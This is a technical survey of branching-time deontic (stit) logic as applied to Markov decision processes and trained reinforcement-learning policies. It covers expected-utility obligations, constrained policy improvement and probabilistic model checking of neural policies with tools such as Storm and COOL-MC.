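# Branching-time normative evaluation of learned policies and world models

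## What branching-time evaluation needs from a model

Branching-time normative evaluation judges an agent against a tree of the ways events could have gone. It combines temporal logic, which describes how facts change over time, with deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. The combined logic can express that an agent broke a rule, that it could have kept the rule, or that a better action was available when it acted. Philosophers developed these logics for agents whose options are listed in advance, but language models and neural networks trained by trial and error come without such a list. Different normative claims need different parts of the tree, so how much of it must be recovered from these systems depends on the claims one wants to make.

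### Moments, histories and choices

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025), Saul Kripke sketched the tree model of branching time in a 1958 letter to the philosopher Arthur Prior, who worked it out during the 1960s. The tree's nodes are moments, ordered from earlier to later. A moment can have several futures but only one past, so if two moments both precede a third, one of the two precedes the other. A history is a maximal chain of moments, or one complete course of events. Many histories can pass through the same moment and diverge later, so what is possible depends on the time. For example, a courier at the depot can take either of two routes, but a minute after it starts down one road, only the histories along that road remain possible.

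*Facing the Future* (2001), by Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu, adds agents to the tree. A choice point is a moment at which an agent has more than one available action. The actions divide the histories through that moment into non-overlapping choice cells, and acting rules out every history outside one cell. The agent cannot pick a single history, because chance, other agents and its own later choices decide among those left in the cell. Two histories that divide only after that moment must be in the same cell. When several agents act at once, every combination of their choices must leave at least one history, so no agent can remove another's options at that moment.

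Stit logic takes its name from its basic operator, "sees to it that". Because a sentence about the future can be true on one history and false on another, the logic evaluates sentences at a moment m together with a history h that passes through it:

m/h ⊨ [i]A if and only if m/h′ ⊨ A for every history h′ in the same choice cell of agent i at m as h.

Agent i sees to it that A when its present action guarantees A, whatever else happens. Under this definition, an agent also sees to it that two and two make four, so a stricter, "deliberative" version adds that A must be false on some history through m. □A means that A is settled, or true on every history through m, and ◇A means that A is true on at least one. ◇[i]A therefore means that agent i has the ability to guarantee A through some action open to it.

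Defining what an agent ought to do is harder. Bartha's 2002 review of *Agency and Deontic Logic*, a 2001 book by the philosopher John Horty, retells a counterexample to the older analysis, on which A ought to be the case if A holds in all the ideal worlds. Suppose someone can bet five dollars on a coin toss, double or nothing. In the best world she gambles and wins, so on this analysis it ought to be that she gambles, whatever the odds. Horty compares actions instead of worlds. One action dominates another if it does at least as well in every circumstance and strictly better in some. With finitely many actions, an agent ought to see to it that A when every undominated action guarantees A. Gambling does worse than refraining if she loses the toss and better if she wins, so neither action dominates the other, and she has no obligation to gamble or to refrain.

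Horty ranked histories by numbers, but the logic can do without them. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, mark some of an agent's choice cells as ideal, at least one at every moment, and let the agent be obliged to see to whatever holds throughout the ideal cells. Their example is Jade, a cyclist in London. She ought to ride on the left, it is possible that she rides on the left, and she sees to it that she does not:

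⊗left ∧ ◇left ∧ [Jade]¬left.

The middle part means only that riding on the left is possible. A theorem of the logic, ⊗A → ◇[i]A, implies that some action of Jade's would guarantee it. This theorem is the formal version of "ought implies can". The whole formula describes a violation that Jade could have avoided, which a record of her ride alone would not establish.

### States, policies and probabilities

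Engineers usually describe an agent's surroundings with a different structure, the Markov decision process (MDP). *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the program Storm, defines an MDP by a finite set of states with a starting state, a finite set of actions, a transition function and a labelling. The transition function gives the probabilities of the next states for each action available in a state. The labelling lists the facts that hold in each state.

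The tutorial's running example is a children's game in which the players race a raven to an orchard. Each round consists of a die throw and then a response. In most states the player has only one action, such as picking the fruit shown on the die. If the die shows a basket, the player can pick any remaining fruit. The choice points of this MDP are therefore easy to identify, because they are the states with more than one available action. A reduced version of the game has 90 states and the full version has about 22,500.

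A policy assigns an action to each path up to the present, or to each state if it is memoryless. Horty's *Strategic Oughts* (2001) uses nearly the same object in stit logic, a strategy that assigns to each moment one of the actions available there. Once a policy fixes every choice, the MDP becomes an induced Markov chain, with a single distribution over next states in each state.

Belnap, Perloff and Xu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, note that a repeatable state, unlike a moment, can follow from either of two incompatible pasts. Turning an MDP into a tree therefore requires treating every finite path from the starting state as a separate moment. A state that the agent can reach in five ways then appears at five or more moments. If the agent made a promise along one of those ways, it may have an obligation at one of the moments and not at the others.

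An autonomous courier starts at a depot and must deliver a parcel. It can take the short route, which enters a protected area with probability 0.1, or the long route, which enters it with probability 0.02. The courier's only choice is at the depot, and chance determines what happens on the road. The relevant label is "in the protected area."

Probabilistic computation tree logic, PCTL, expresses requirements on such models by bounding the probability of the paths that have some property. The formula

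P≤0.05 [F protected]

is true in a state if the paths from it that eventually (F) reach the protected area have a total probability of at most 0.05. Other path operators express that something holds in the next state (X), always (G) or until something else does (U). A probabilistic model checker such as Storm computes the probability from the model and compares it with the bound. A policy that always takes the long route satisfies the formula at the depot, and one that always takes the short route does not. A policy that takes the short route with probability q enters with probability 0.02 + 0.08q, so it stays within the bound as long as q is no more than 0.375. Model checkers can also ask about all policies at once. The lowest probability any courier policy can reach is 0.02 and the highest is 0.1.

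### Why a set of histories is not enough

A log of what an agent did, or even of everything it might do, can omit which actions were available at each moment, and obligations depend on that. Suppose an agent first does *a* and then either *b* or *c*, where *b* breaks a norm and *c* keeps it. Two systems fit this description. In the open system, *a* leads to a single moment at which both *b* and *c* are available. In the settled system, *a* leads either to a moment at which only *b* is available or to one at which only *c* is, so the split happens during the first step. The logs from both systems contain the same two sequences, *a* then *b* and *a* then *c*. If half of the runs go each way in both systems, the frequencies match too.

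Suppose that a run has reached the point just after a, and that b follows. In the open system, the agent could have ensured compliance with the norm by choosing c and ought to have done so, so it committed an avoidable violation. In the settled system, b was the only action available, so the agent could not have ensured compliance at that moment. Since ought implies can, it had no obligation to comply then.

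Whether anything went wrong earlier in the settled system depends on what produced the split. If the agent had two ways of doing a, one leading to b and the other to c, it had a choice point at the start and ought to have taken the way leading to c. If a coin toss produced the split, the agent had no choice anywhere. The branching-time formula for "after a, b is possible next and c is possible next" is true of the open system and false of the settled one. But it does not distinguish a split made by the agent from one made by the coin, which is why stit logic adds choice cells to the tree.

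Histories, properly understood, do contain the difference, because the two histories share the moment after a only in the open system, not in the settled one. Logicians have even built moments out of histories, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Branching Time* reports that the construction needs extra structure on the set of histories, either a topology or a relation that specifies which histories are closer to which. Ordinary logs lack this structure. Two runs with the same recorded state may be at the same moment or at two moments that the record fails to distinguish.

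The gap has practical consequences for learning norms from behaviour. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little let an agent watch norm-following shoppers in a simulated supermarket. If all the shoppers it has seen in a given state took the same action, the agent treats that action as obligatory. If they took different actions, it treats each of them as permitted. It treats every action it has not seen as forbidden. The rule is deliberately cautious, and Scheutz and Little acknowledge its weakness, which is that an action nobody takes may simply be a poor way of shopping. The rule stipulates a prohibition even though the observed trajectories are equally compatible with a preference and, in some states, with there having been no alternative.

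### Six requirements

A model that is to support the full range of normative claims has to supply six things.

1. Identifiable choice points. One must be able to tell at which moments the agent had more than one action open to it, and which actions those were. In the courier's case this is the depot, with two routes.

2. The outcomes of untaken actions. If the courier took the short route, the model must still contain what the long route could have led to. Rare outcomes count here. A guarantee is a claim about every history in a choice cell, so a model that leaves out the unlikely bad ones will make false guarantees come out true.

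3. Choice kept apart from chance. A courier that takes the short route in 30 per cent of its runs may be following a randomising policy, or a closed gate may be sending it that way. The numbers look alike in a log, and only the former is something the courier does.

4. Labels. A norm about protected areas applies only if something in the model marks the states that lie in one. Engineers write these marks into a hand-built MDP. The internal states of a trained network are vectors of numbers without any.

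5. Probabilities, both for what follows each action and, where the policy randomises, for the actions themselves.

6. A ranking of outcomes or an explicit norm. Nothing in the courier's transition probabilities makes entering the area bad. Someone has to put that in, and has to decide whose ranking counts. Bartha objects to Horty on this score that a single value for each history, the same for all agents, hides conflicts between them: if the bookmaker's losses weigh as much as the gambler's winnings, all outcomes of the gamble are equally good.

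### Four kinds of normative claim

Few claims need all six. "The courier entered the protected area on Tuesday, and that was forbidden" is a verdict on a single history. Checking it requires a labelled record of the run and a norm, but no information about what else the courier could have done.

"Under its present policy, the courier enters the area with probability at most 0.05" is a probability bound given a policy. Checking it requires the induced Markov chain, or at least the probabilities of the paths through it. The model again does not need to include the alternatives, because the policy has already settled every choice. The bound also does not depend on how much of the risk comes from randomised choices and how much from the road.

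Whether a violation was avoidable again depends on the alternatives to the action taken. Suppose the courier took the short route and entered the area. On the strict reading, this was avoidable only if some action had no violating history in its cell, and none did, since the long route also sometimes enters the area. On a weaker reading, it is enough that another action carried less risk, and the long route did, at 0.02 against 0.1. Both readings require the possible outcomes of the long route, and the weaker one also requires probabilities. A courier that has always taken the short route will have no record of the long route's outcomes.

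Obligations that compare choices, such as "the courier ought to take the long route", require the most from a model. Suppose that only entering the area matters and that delay doesn't. Whether dominance yields the obligation depends on how the hazards on the two routes are related, which the MDP doesn't specify. Suppose first that fog is the only hazard. In heavy fog, with probability 0.02, the courier strays into the area on either route, and in light fog, with probability 0.08, it strays only on the short one. The long route is then never worse and sometimes better, so it dominates, and the obligation follows without weighing probabilities. If each route instead has its own independent hazards, then in some circumstances the courier would enter the area on the long route but not on the short one, so neither route dominates. In both cases, the probability of entering the area is 0.1 on the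 short route and 0.02 on the long one. Horty's framework, as Bartha observes, had no means of representing probabilities, so it imposes no obligation on the courier when the hazards are independent. Later systems, including Expected Act Utilitarian logic, compare expected values instead, so they also need to know how bad the delay is.

| Requirement | Verdict on one history | Probability bound given a policy | Avoidable violation | Obligation comparing choices |
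|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice points | no | no | yes | yes |
| Outcomes of untaken actions | no | no | yes | yes |
| Choice apart from chance | no | no | yes | yes |
| Labels | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Probabilities | no | yes | only for claims about lower risk | yes, unless dominance decides |
| Ranking or norm | norm | norm with a bound | norm | ranking, or choices marked as ideal |

### How far single histories go

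Many everyday rules, such as stopping at red lights, staying out of the reserve or returning the van by six, concern only what actually happens, so a record of events is enough to tell whether someone complied. In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni express such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has the same path operators as PCTL but evaluates them on a single path, without probabilities or branches. A state violates the obligation "p, when q" if q is true in it and p is false, and a path complies if it contains no such state. The formula G(q → p), "always, if q then p", is true of exactly the compliant paths. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by reward, already has tools for keeping an agent to such formulas.

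Real norms have exceptions, priorities and definitions, so Neufeld and colleagues write them in a defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule holds unless a stronger one overrides it. An algorithm then goes through every combination of labels, uses a theorem prover to find the combinations that violate the norms, and produces an LTL formula that requires the agent to avoid states with those combinations. The running time grows exponentially with the number of labels, but the algorithm only needs to run once, before training. For norms about states, Neufeld and colleagues prove that a path satisfies the formula if and only if it breaks no norm.

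One test of the method used a small game in which a merchant gathers wood and ore in a forest and carries them to market. One set of norms forbids deforestation and counts picking up wood as deforestation, but permits it if the merchant has no wood yet. The best path under the resulting formula matches the behaviour produced by a separate "normative supervisor", a program that filters out forbidden actions while the agent runs. The evidence is modest, since the game was fully deterministic and the best compliant paths were picked by hand because the software for enforcing the formulas was unfinished. Still, the example illustrates that exceptions and definitions alone are no reason to use a tree.

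Neufeld and colleagues prove that no LTL operator can represent obligation and be true on exactly the compliant paths. The negation of an obligation is a permission, and every path complies with a permission because no path can violate one. A path that complies with the obligation would then have to satisfy both the operator and its negation. LTL can therefore describe compliant behaviour but cannot express that the agent was free to do otherwise.

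Actions are also hard to express, because the labels describe states. A driver at a red light has not yet broken the law, and will do so only if she doesn't stop. The authors replace each action with the change it brings about, so that "cutting down a tree" becomes "a tree here now, and wood here next". But other actions can bring about the same change. If there is already wood in the cell next to a tree, the formula also forbids a merchant who is already carrying wood from walking from the tree's cell to that one.

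The hardest case is an obligation that takes effect when the agent has broken another. The standard example is "do not kill, but if you kill, kill gently." If an evaluation accepts only fully compliant paths, nobody kills on them, so the rule about gentleness has no effect. If it also accepts paths that break the main rule but follow the fallback, then, as Neufeld and colleagues show, the main rule has no effect (leaving aside cases where other norms depend on it), and killing gently is rated as highly as not killing. The looser standard suits a contract under which a party may either perform or pay compensation, but not a prohibition on murder.

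The merchant game shows why a model needs to represent the actions an agent does not take. A "pacifist" merchant should keep out of dangerous areas and, if it does end up in one, hand its goods to the bandits. Under full compliance it cannot leave its home area, because the only way out leads through danger. Under the looser standard its best path runs through both dangerous areas, although it could have avoided one of them. The merchant was meant to enter danger only when it had no other way, a condition that depends on all the actions available to it. Adding a label, "no safe way forward", would turn this condition into an ordinary LTL formula over single histories, but placing the label correctly requires checking the alternatives in each state and where they lead. The supervisor program, which did produce the desired behaviour, had a list of the available actions in each state and which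 of them would break a norm at once. When all of them would, it allowed the least bad. Because it looked only one step ahead, it could not steer the agent away from a position in which every remaining action breaks some norm.

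## From a Markov decision process to histories and obligations

A hand-written Markov decision process already meets most of the six requirements, and a reward for each state adds a ranking of outcomes. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, in *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (2022), turn such a model into a stit tree and compute the agent's obligations from it. Their logic, Expected Act Utilitarianism (EAU), follows Horty's but defines the best actions by expected value instead of dominance.

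### Unrolling the model into a tree

The MDP's starting state becomes the root of the tree. Each action available in that state becomes a choice cell, and each state that can follow the action becomes a later moment, reached with the transition probability given by the MDP. The same procedure applies at each new moment, without end if the MDP runs forever. Each moment has the same labels as its state. A complete run of the MDP is a history, and a state that the agent visits three times appears on that history as three moments.

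Shea-Blymyer and Abbas identify a moment with a state-time pair. This works only if the agent cannot reach the same state at the same time in two ways. Suppose both of the courier's routes cross the same bridge after ten minutes. The pair "bridge, ten minutes" would then have two pasts, which a tree does not allow. It would also break the condition "no choice between undivided histories", which Makarova and Abbas (2025) list in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Under this condition, two histories through a moment lie in the same choice cell if they share any later moment. Two histories that met at the bridge would therefore have to lie in one cell at the depot, and the courier would have no choice between the two routes there.

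The solution is to give every sequence of states and actions its own moment, so the bridge appears twice in the tree. Makarova and Abbas give each action a new name at every moment and record the original MDP action as its type. Taking the short route on Monday and taking it on Tuesday are therefore two actions of the same type.

The value of a history is the discounted sum of the rewards along it:

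Value(h) = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Here R(s) is the reward for entering state s, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the courier receives a reward of 100 on delivery, after two steps on the short route and three on the long one. It loses p if it enters the protected area, which can happen only at the first step. With γ = 0.9, the discounted delivery reward is 81 on the short route and 72.9 on the long one. The expected discounted loss is 0.1 × 0.9 × p on the short route and 0.02 × 0.9 × p on the long one. The long route therefore has the higher expected value if p is more than 112.5.

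### Action quality and the momentary ought

The quality Q(K) of an action K is the expected value of taking it and then choosing as well as possible. If no later choice affects the value, Q(K) is an ordinary average over the histories h in the choice cell:

Q(K) = Σ Pr(h | m) · Value(h).

Otherwise, Q(K) depends on the best action K′ at each next moment m′ that K can lead to:

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′ | m) · max Q(K′).

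The first formula works for trees with finitely many histories. In an infinite tree, each history may have probability zero, so an integral must replace the sum. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that with discounted rewards, the second formula becomes the Bellman equation, which defines optimal policies in reinforcement learning. An action is therefore optimal in the tree exactly when it is optimal in the MDP, and standard MDP solvers can find optimal actions.

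An agent ought to see to it that A if every optimal action at that moment guarantees A:

m/h ⊨ ⊗[i cstit: A] if and only if m/h′ ⊨ A for every history h′ in every optimal action of agent i at m.

The cstit operator is the basic "sees to it that" of stit logic, and its "c" stands for Brian Chellas. If the courier loses 150 for entering the protected area, the short route is worth 67.5 and the long route 70.2. Only the long route is optimal, and its probability of entering the area is 0.02, so the courier ought to see to it that P≤0.05 [F protected]. Under dominance, the courier had no such obligation when the two routes had independent hazards.

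Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also prove that ought implies can, but their formula for it is too strong. They print ⊗[i cstit: A] → [i cstit: A], which would make it impossible for an agent to violate an obligation. Their proof establishes only that some available action guarantees A, so the consequent should be ◇[i cstit: A].

The paper's own example has two choice points. At the first moment, m, the agent chooses between K1 and K2. K2 leads by chance to one of two histories. K1 leads with certainty to a second moment, m′, where the agent chooses between K3 and K4.

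| History | Actions | Facts true on it | Probability given those actions | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | K1, then K3 | A | 1 | 7 |
| h2 | K1, then K4 | B, H | 0.7 | 8 |
| h3 | K1, then K4 | B, T | 0.3 | 4 |
| h4 | K2 | B, H | 0.5 | 10 |
| h5 | K2 | B, T | 0.5 | 5 |

The quality of K2 is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. At m′, K3 is worth 7 and K4 is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8, so K1 is worth 7, the value of the better continuation. K2 is therefore the only optimal action at m. B is true on both of K2's histories, so the agent ought to see to it that B. It has no obligation to see to it that H, because K2 leaves H to chance, but it ought to make H at least 50 per cent likely.

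Suppose the agent takes K1 anyway. At m′ the optimal action is K3, so the agent now ought to see to it that A. This obligation takes effect only after the agent has violated another. Obligations of this kind caused trouble for linear temporal logic, but they cause none in the tree because each moment has its own optimal actions. This works only if the fallback obligation concerns a later choice. Someone who kills chooses how to kill as part of the same choice, so "if you kill, kill gently" requires a conditional obligation at a single moment, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left conditional obligations to future work.

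### Obligations on a whole strategy

If the value of h1 rises from 7 to 10, K3 is worth 10, and so is K1, which overtakes K2. The best plan is now to take K1 and then K3, which leads with certainty to h1, where A is true. Yet the agent has no obligation at m to see to it that A, because it could take K4 after K1, so the choice cell of K1 still contains h2 and h3, on which A is false. It also has no obligation to see to it that B, because B is false on h1. The quality of K1 is its value if the agent chooses well at m′, but K1 guarantees only what holds however the agent chooses there.

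Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, add a strategic ought that evaluates the plan as a whole. A strategy is optimal if it uses only optimal actions at every moment. The agent has a strategic obligation to ensure A if A holds on every history that can result from any optimal strategy:

m/h ⊨ ⊗[i s-stit: A] if and only if m/h′ ⊨ A for every optimal strategy π and every history h′ through m that is consistent with π.

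With the original values, the optimal strategy is to take K2, so the agent strategically ought to ensure B. After the change, the optimal strategy is to take K1 and then K3, so the agent strategically ought to ensure A.

The strategic version fits reinforcement learning better, since the goal of training is a policy for all states together. It is riskier advice for an agent that may not carry out the plan. If h1 is worth 10, an agent that takes K1 and then departs from the plan by taking K4 gets 6.8 on average, less than the 7.5 it would get from K2.

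### Checking obligations by machine

To check a momentary ought, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's 2022 program uses value iteration to find all the optimal actions at the start, applying the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle. For each optimal action, it copies the MDP and restricts the agent to that action at the start. It passes each copy to the model checker PRISM, and the obligation holds if every copy satisfies the PCTL formula.

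These copies leave the agent's later choices open, so P≥0.6 [F goal] requires that the agent reach the goal with probability at least 0.6 whatever policy it follows after the first action. The negated bound ¬P≤0.6 [F goal] requires only that some later policy reach the goal with probability above 0.6, so an agent can satisfy this formula and then never go near the goal. The program reported an obligation of this second form for a small grid world with a cliff, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that any first move would satisfy it.

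The 2024 program for strategic oughts has fewer steps:

1. Find an optimal policy by value iteration.
2. Remove from the MDP every action that the policy does not take.
3. Ask the model checker Storm whether the remaining model satisfies the PCTL formula.

Removing the other actions in the second step leaves an induced Markov chain, so each formula has a single probability to compare with its bound.

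Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested the program on cartpole, a standard control problem in which a cart moves along a track to keep a pole upright. They used a tabular approximation compiled from recorded runs, with 50,000 states, 15 actions per state and 5 possible transitions per action, for a total of over 3 million transitions. Unrolling this model into a tree would give every moment 75 successors and produce more than 31 million moments at the fourth step alone. The program works directly on the MDP, so it never builds the tree.

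They divided the ranges of the pole's angle and the cart's position into fifths and labelled each state by the fifths it fell in. They then wrote 20 formulas with these labels, for example about the pole being in either of the two outermost fifths. For the seven formulas whose times the paper lists, a laptop processor took 47 to 63 seconds to check whether the agent had a strategy that would ensure the formula, and 21 to 25 seconds to check whether the agent had an obligation to ensure it. The obligation check was probably faster because the induced Markov chain had fewer than 200,000 transitions. Checking ability is slower because it depends on the actions that the optimal policy rejects, but it is necessary for showing that a violation was avoidable.

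The cartpole experiment shows that the method can handle models of this size, but it did not use a trained network. Value iteration computed the policy from the table, which was built from recorded runs of an agent acting at random. The paper's abstract claims that tabular models of this kind "accurately abstract neural decision policies", but the experiment does not test this. A network trained on the same task might act differently from the optimal policy in some states. It would still have the obligations that the program computed, since those depend only on the model and its reward, but it might fail to meet them. Testing whether it meets them would require checking the network's own choices.

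Ties between optimal policies are another weakness. By definition, a strategic obligation must hold under every optimal strategy, but the program assumes there is only one and breaks ties by a fixed rule. If the courier's loss for entering the protected area is exactly 112.5, both routes are optimal. The courier then has no obligation to stay within the 0.05 bound, because the short route exceeds it. The program would report an obligation if its rule selected the long route. Such ties occur in small models. One of the two MDPs that Makarova and Abbas use in their experiments, a six-state model, has two optimal policies under one of their constraints.

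Shea-Blymyer and Abbas acknowledge the simplification and suggest returning "true" only if all optimal policies satisfy the formula. If the second step removed only the non-optimal actions, all remaining policies would be optimal, and Storm could compute the highest and lowest probabilities over them without checking each policy separately. Near-ties would still need care, because value iteration stops at approximate values and a small rounding error can make one of two equally good actions look better.

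### Do the obligations inherit the faults of the reward?

An EAU obligation is only as sound as the reward function it is derived from. If the courier loses 100 for entering the protected area instead of 150, the short route is worth 72 and the long route 71.1. The courier then no longer has an obligation to stay within the 0.05 bound. Instead, it has an obligation to see to it that P≥0.1 [F protected], because its only optimal action guarantees a 10 per cent chance of entering. This "ought" only describes what the policy that earns the most reward does, and nobody would regard it as a moral requirement.

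Shea-Blymyer and Abbas partly accept this description. In the 2022 paper they argue that a reward implicitly embeds ethical and social values, and that designers can use the logic to find out which ones. A designer who expects a nurse robot to be obligated to help patients might be surprised to find that it is also obligated to speed away afterwards at least 40 per cent of the time. On this view, finding an objectionable obligation is useful because it reveals a fault in the reward.

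Informative obligations are hard to find. Listing even fairly short formulas can produce over 100,000 obligations, many of them trivial, since anything true on every history also counts as an "obligation" of the agent. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore built a search tool that learns from a designer's ratings and proposes further valid formulas. They tested it on the cliff world with four graduate students. On average, the students rated the tool's formulas 66 out of 100 for interest and random formulas 13. The test had only four participants and used a grid world without ethical content, so it provides little evidence about whether designers would find serious faults in a real reward.

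Another response is to change what the numbers measure. *From Actions to Obligations* (2026), which develops a deontic logic of actions, endorses putting obligations on the same formal scale as expected utility, with expected moral value in place of personal utility. EAU's mathematics would work equally well with moral values, but someone would have to supply them, since the reward used in training usually describes the agent's task.

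In their 2024 paper, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also consider a conflict between the reward and the norm. A drone carrying a heart for transplant through high winds is rewarded for reaching the hospital quickly, but the design team requires it to avoid a playground with probability above 0.75. The policy with the highest expected reward, about 142, almost never avoids the playground. Their best method adjusts the policy to improve its chance of avoiding the playground when that chance is below the threshold, and to improve its expected reward otherwise. The resulting policy approximately met the threshold, with an expected reward of almost 120.

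The result is sensible, but it does not fit the definition of a strategic obligation, which derives the drone's obligations from its optimal policy. Under that policy, the drone flies over the playground. Adjusting the policy changes what the drone does but does not change its obligations unless the reward also changes. The requirement to avoid the playground must therefore come from something other than the reward.

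### Separating the mission from the norm

Makarova and Abbas make this separation explicit. Their example is a home-care robot that must remind someone to take medication, help with a shower and prepare breakfast. A reward for speed is easy to write, but the fastest order may conflict with social expectations, such as breakfast after the shower on most days, or medication after breakfast except on fasting days. In their formulation, the reward describes only the mission, and a separate deontic formula states the norm. The robot should follow the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy the formula.

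This answers the objection for the mission's reward, because a badly chosen reward for speed can no longer create an obligation to hurry. But in EAU all obligations derive from values, so Makarova and Abbas posit a second, implicit reward for the norm and equate satisfying the norm with acting optimally under that reward. On their account, the agent maximises the mission's reward among the policies that are optimal under the norm's reward.

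Makarova and Abbas raise a doubt about this themselves. They suspect that some PCTL requirements cannot be captured by any reward on individual states, as other researchers have proved for LTL. If they are right, one would have to assign values directly to whole histories, using a logical statement of which histories are best. The logic would then define the values that were supposed to justify it. They admit that this seems to make the values unnecessary, which goes against the basic premise of utilitarian stit logic.

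For norms with probability bounds, the problem is worse than they suggest. Suppose a coin toss sends the courier to one of two depots, and at each depot it can take a safe route or one that enters the protected area with probability 0.08. Under a bound of 0.05, the courier may plan to take the risky route from either depot but not from both, since the total risk is 0.04 for one and 0.08 for both. If values on histories are to make exactly the permitted policies optimal, switching to the risky route at either depot alone must not lower the expected value. The depots lie on separate branches, so their contributions add, and switching at both does not lower the expected value either. The forbidden policy is therefore also optimal. No values on histories, whether or not they come from state rewards, can reproduce this norm exactly.

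One could instead choose values that penalise every entry into the area. The best policies would then comply, but they would take no risk, although the norm permits some. It is therefore better to treat the norm as an explicit constraint than to derive it from a reward. Stit logic can accommodate this, since Lyon and van Berkel's version uses no numerical values. However, marking individual choice cells as ideal would not capture the bound on risk either, because each risky choice is acceptable on its own and only the combination breaks the norm.

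### Improving a policy under a constraint

Makarova and Abbas's algorithm does not need the implicit reward. It takes an MDP and a constraint of the form P≥λ [Φ U Ψ], which requires that, with probability at least λ, Φ hold until Ψ does. It starts from a policy that satisfies the constraint and goes through the states one by one. At each state it does the following:

1. Compute the expected reward of the current policy and, for every state, the probability x of satisfying Φ U Ψ from there.
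2. For each action a available in the state s, compute the probability of success after taking it, Y(s,a) = Σ T(s,a,s′) · x(s′), where T gives the transition probabilities.
3. Keep the actions for which Y(s,a) is at least λ. If success is impossible from s, keep them all.
4. Among these, switch to the action with the highest expected reward if it improves on the current one.

The algorithm stops when a full pass changes nothing. Makarova and Abbas state a theorem that it always ends with a policy that satisfies the constraint and is locally optimal, meaning that no change at a single state would increase the reward without breaking the constraint. They argue that every change preserves the constraint and increases the value, and that an MDP has only finitely many deterministic policies.

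The first part of this argument does not hold for the algorithm as written. The constraint applies at the starting state, but the third step compares each action's probability with λ at the state where the agent takes it. Suppose the courier must deliver without first entering the protected area, with probability at least λ = 0.9. On leaving the depot, it strays into the area with probability 0.1 and otherwise reaches a crossroads. From there, a slow road always succeeds and a fast road succeeds with probability 0.9. A policy that takes the slow road succeeds with probability 0.9 overall, which just meets the constraint. The fast road also passes the test at the crossroads, because its probability there equals λ, and it earns more because it is faster. The algorithm therefore switches to the fast road, which lowers the courier's overall probability of success to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and breaks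 the constraint.

The test can also be too strict, because it excludes a risky action in a state the agent rarely reaches, even when the overall probability would remain high enough. Both problems would be solved if the test computed the probability at the starting state after each proposed change and rejected any change that left this probability below λ. The rest of the proof would then hold.

The final policies reported in the experiments satisfied their constraints. But the two MDPs had only four and six states, so Makarova and Abbas could find the true optimum by trying every policy. The algorithm found the optimum on the four-state MDP. On the six-state MDP, which had a constraint on reaching a target, it stopped at a policy with a value of 26.03, while the best compliant policy had a value of 78.71. Such a local optimum complies with the norm, but the agent carries out its mission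 far less well than the norm allows.

Occasional random changes of action can help the algorithm escape local optima. On the six-state MDP with a constraint on reaching a goal while avoiding a hazard, the algorithm found the true optimum in 42 of 100 runs with the best setting. With unlimited time, random changes would eventually lead to the best policy, but Makarova and Abbas concede that this is little more than brute force. They leave open how to guarantee a global optimum and how to extend the method to agents that cannot observe the full state.

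## What remains when a trained policy is fixed

Checking whether a trained network meets its obligations requires applying its choices to the MDP, which produces a Markov chain. A model checker can then compute the probability that the agent breaks a norm, but the chain includes only the actions the network takes.

### Building the chain from queries

COOL-MC, a tool that Dennis Gross, Nils Jansen, Sebastian Junges and Guillermo Pérez introduced in 2022, connects trained policies to the model checker Storm. It takes an MDP, a policy and a PCTL formula. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, lists the steps, which begin in the MDP's starting state:

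1. Skip the state if the chain already contains it or if it has no bearing on the formula.
2. Otherwise, add the state with its labels and query the network for an action.
3. Look up which states can follow that action in the MDP, and add the transitions to them with their probabilities.
4. Repeat the procedure for each of those states.

When no new states remain, the tool passes the induced Markov chain to Storm. If the courier's network always picks the short route, the tool never adds the long route. It adds the depot, then the protected area, which is reached with probability 0.1, and the rest of the short road, which is reached with probability 0.9.

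The tool only needs the network's outputs, so the number of layers and neurons doesn't matter. The amount of computation depends on how many states the policy can reach. In Gross's study, a network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons maintains three bridges for 20 years. Each year it chooses between doing nothing, minor maintenance, major maintenance and replacement for each bridge, within a budget that renews every four years. The full MDP has 156,579 states and about 50.9 million transitions. The chain used to check whether any bridge fails has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, and building and checking it took 51 seconds. The probability of a failure was 0.0355, and the probability that some bridge fell into poor condition was 0.36.

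These figures describe the network together with the tool's rule for handling unavailable actions. If the network picks an unavailable action, such as a repair that exceeds the budget, the tool substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order. A deployed system with a different rule could have a different failure probability.

### Policies that randomise

Many trained networks output a probability for each action instead of a single choice. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, handle them in two steps. They first follow every action that has a positive probability, which produces a reduced MDP. They then average over the actions to get the chain:

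P(s,s′) = Σ π(a | s) · T(s,a,s′).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and T gives the MDP's transition probabilities. In their example, the policy moves up from A with probability 0.3, and that move leads to B with probability 0.2. If no other action leads from A to B, the chain goes from A to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

An earlier version of COOL-MC followed only the most probable action in each state. In Crazy Climber, a game in which the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects, this shortcut gave a collision probability of 0, while the full distribution gave 1. This is probably because the query has no time limit, so a small chance of a bad move at every step eventually adds up to certainty. Both methods gave the same results in the other two games, but users can't tell in advance from the shortcut alone when it will be this wrong.

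Using the full distribution also takes more computation. The climber's chain grew from 8,192 states to 40,960, and the time rose from about two and a half minutes to 22. In every test that Gross and Spieker report, the chain for the randomising policy had as many states as the whole MDP. Incremental construction therefore saves much less when a network gives most actions some probability.

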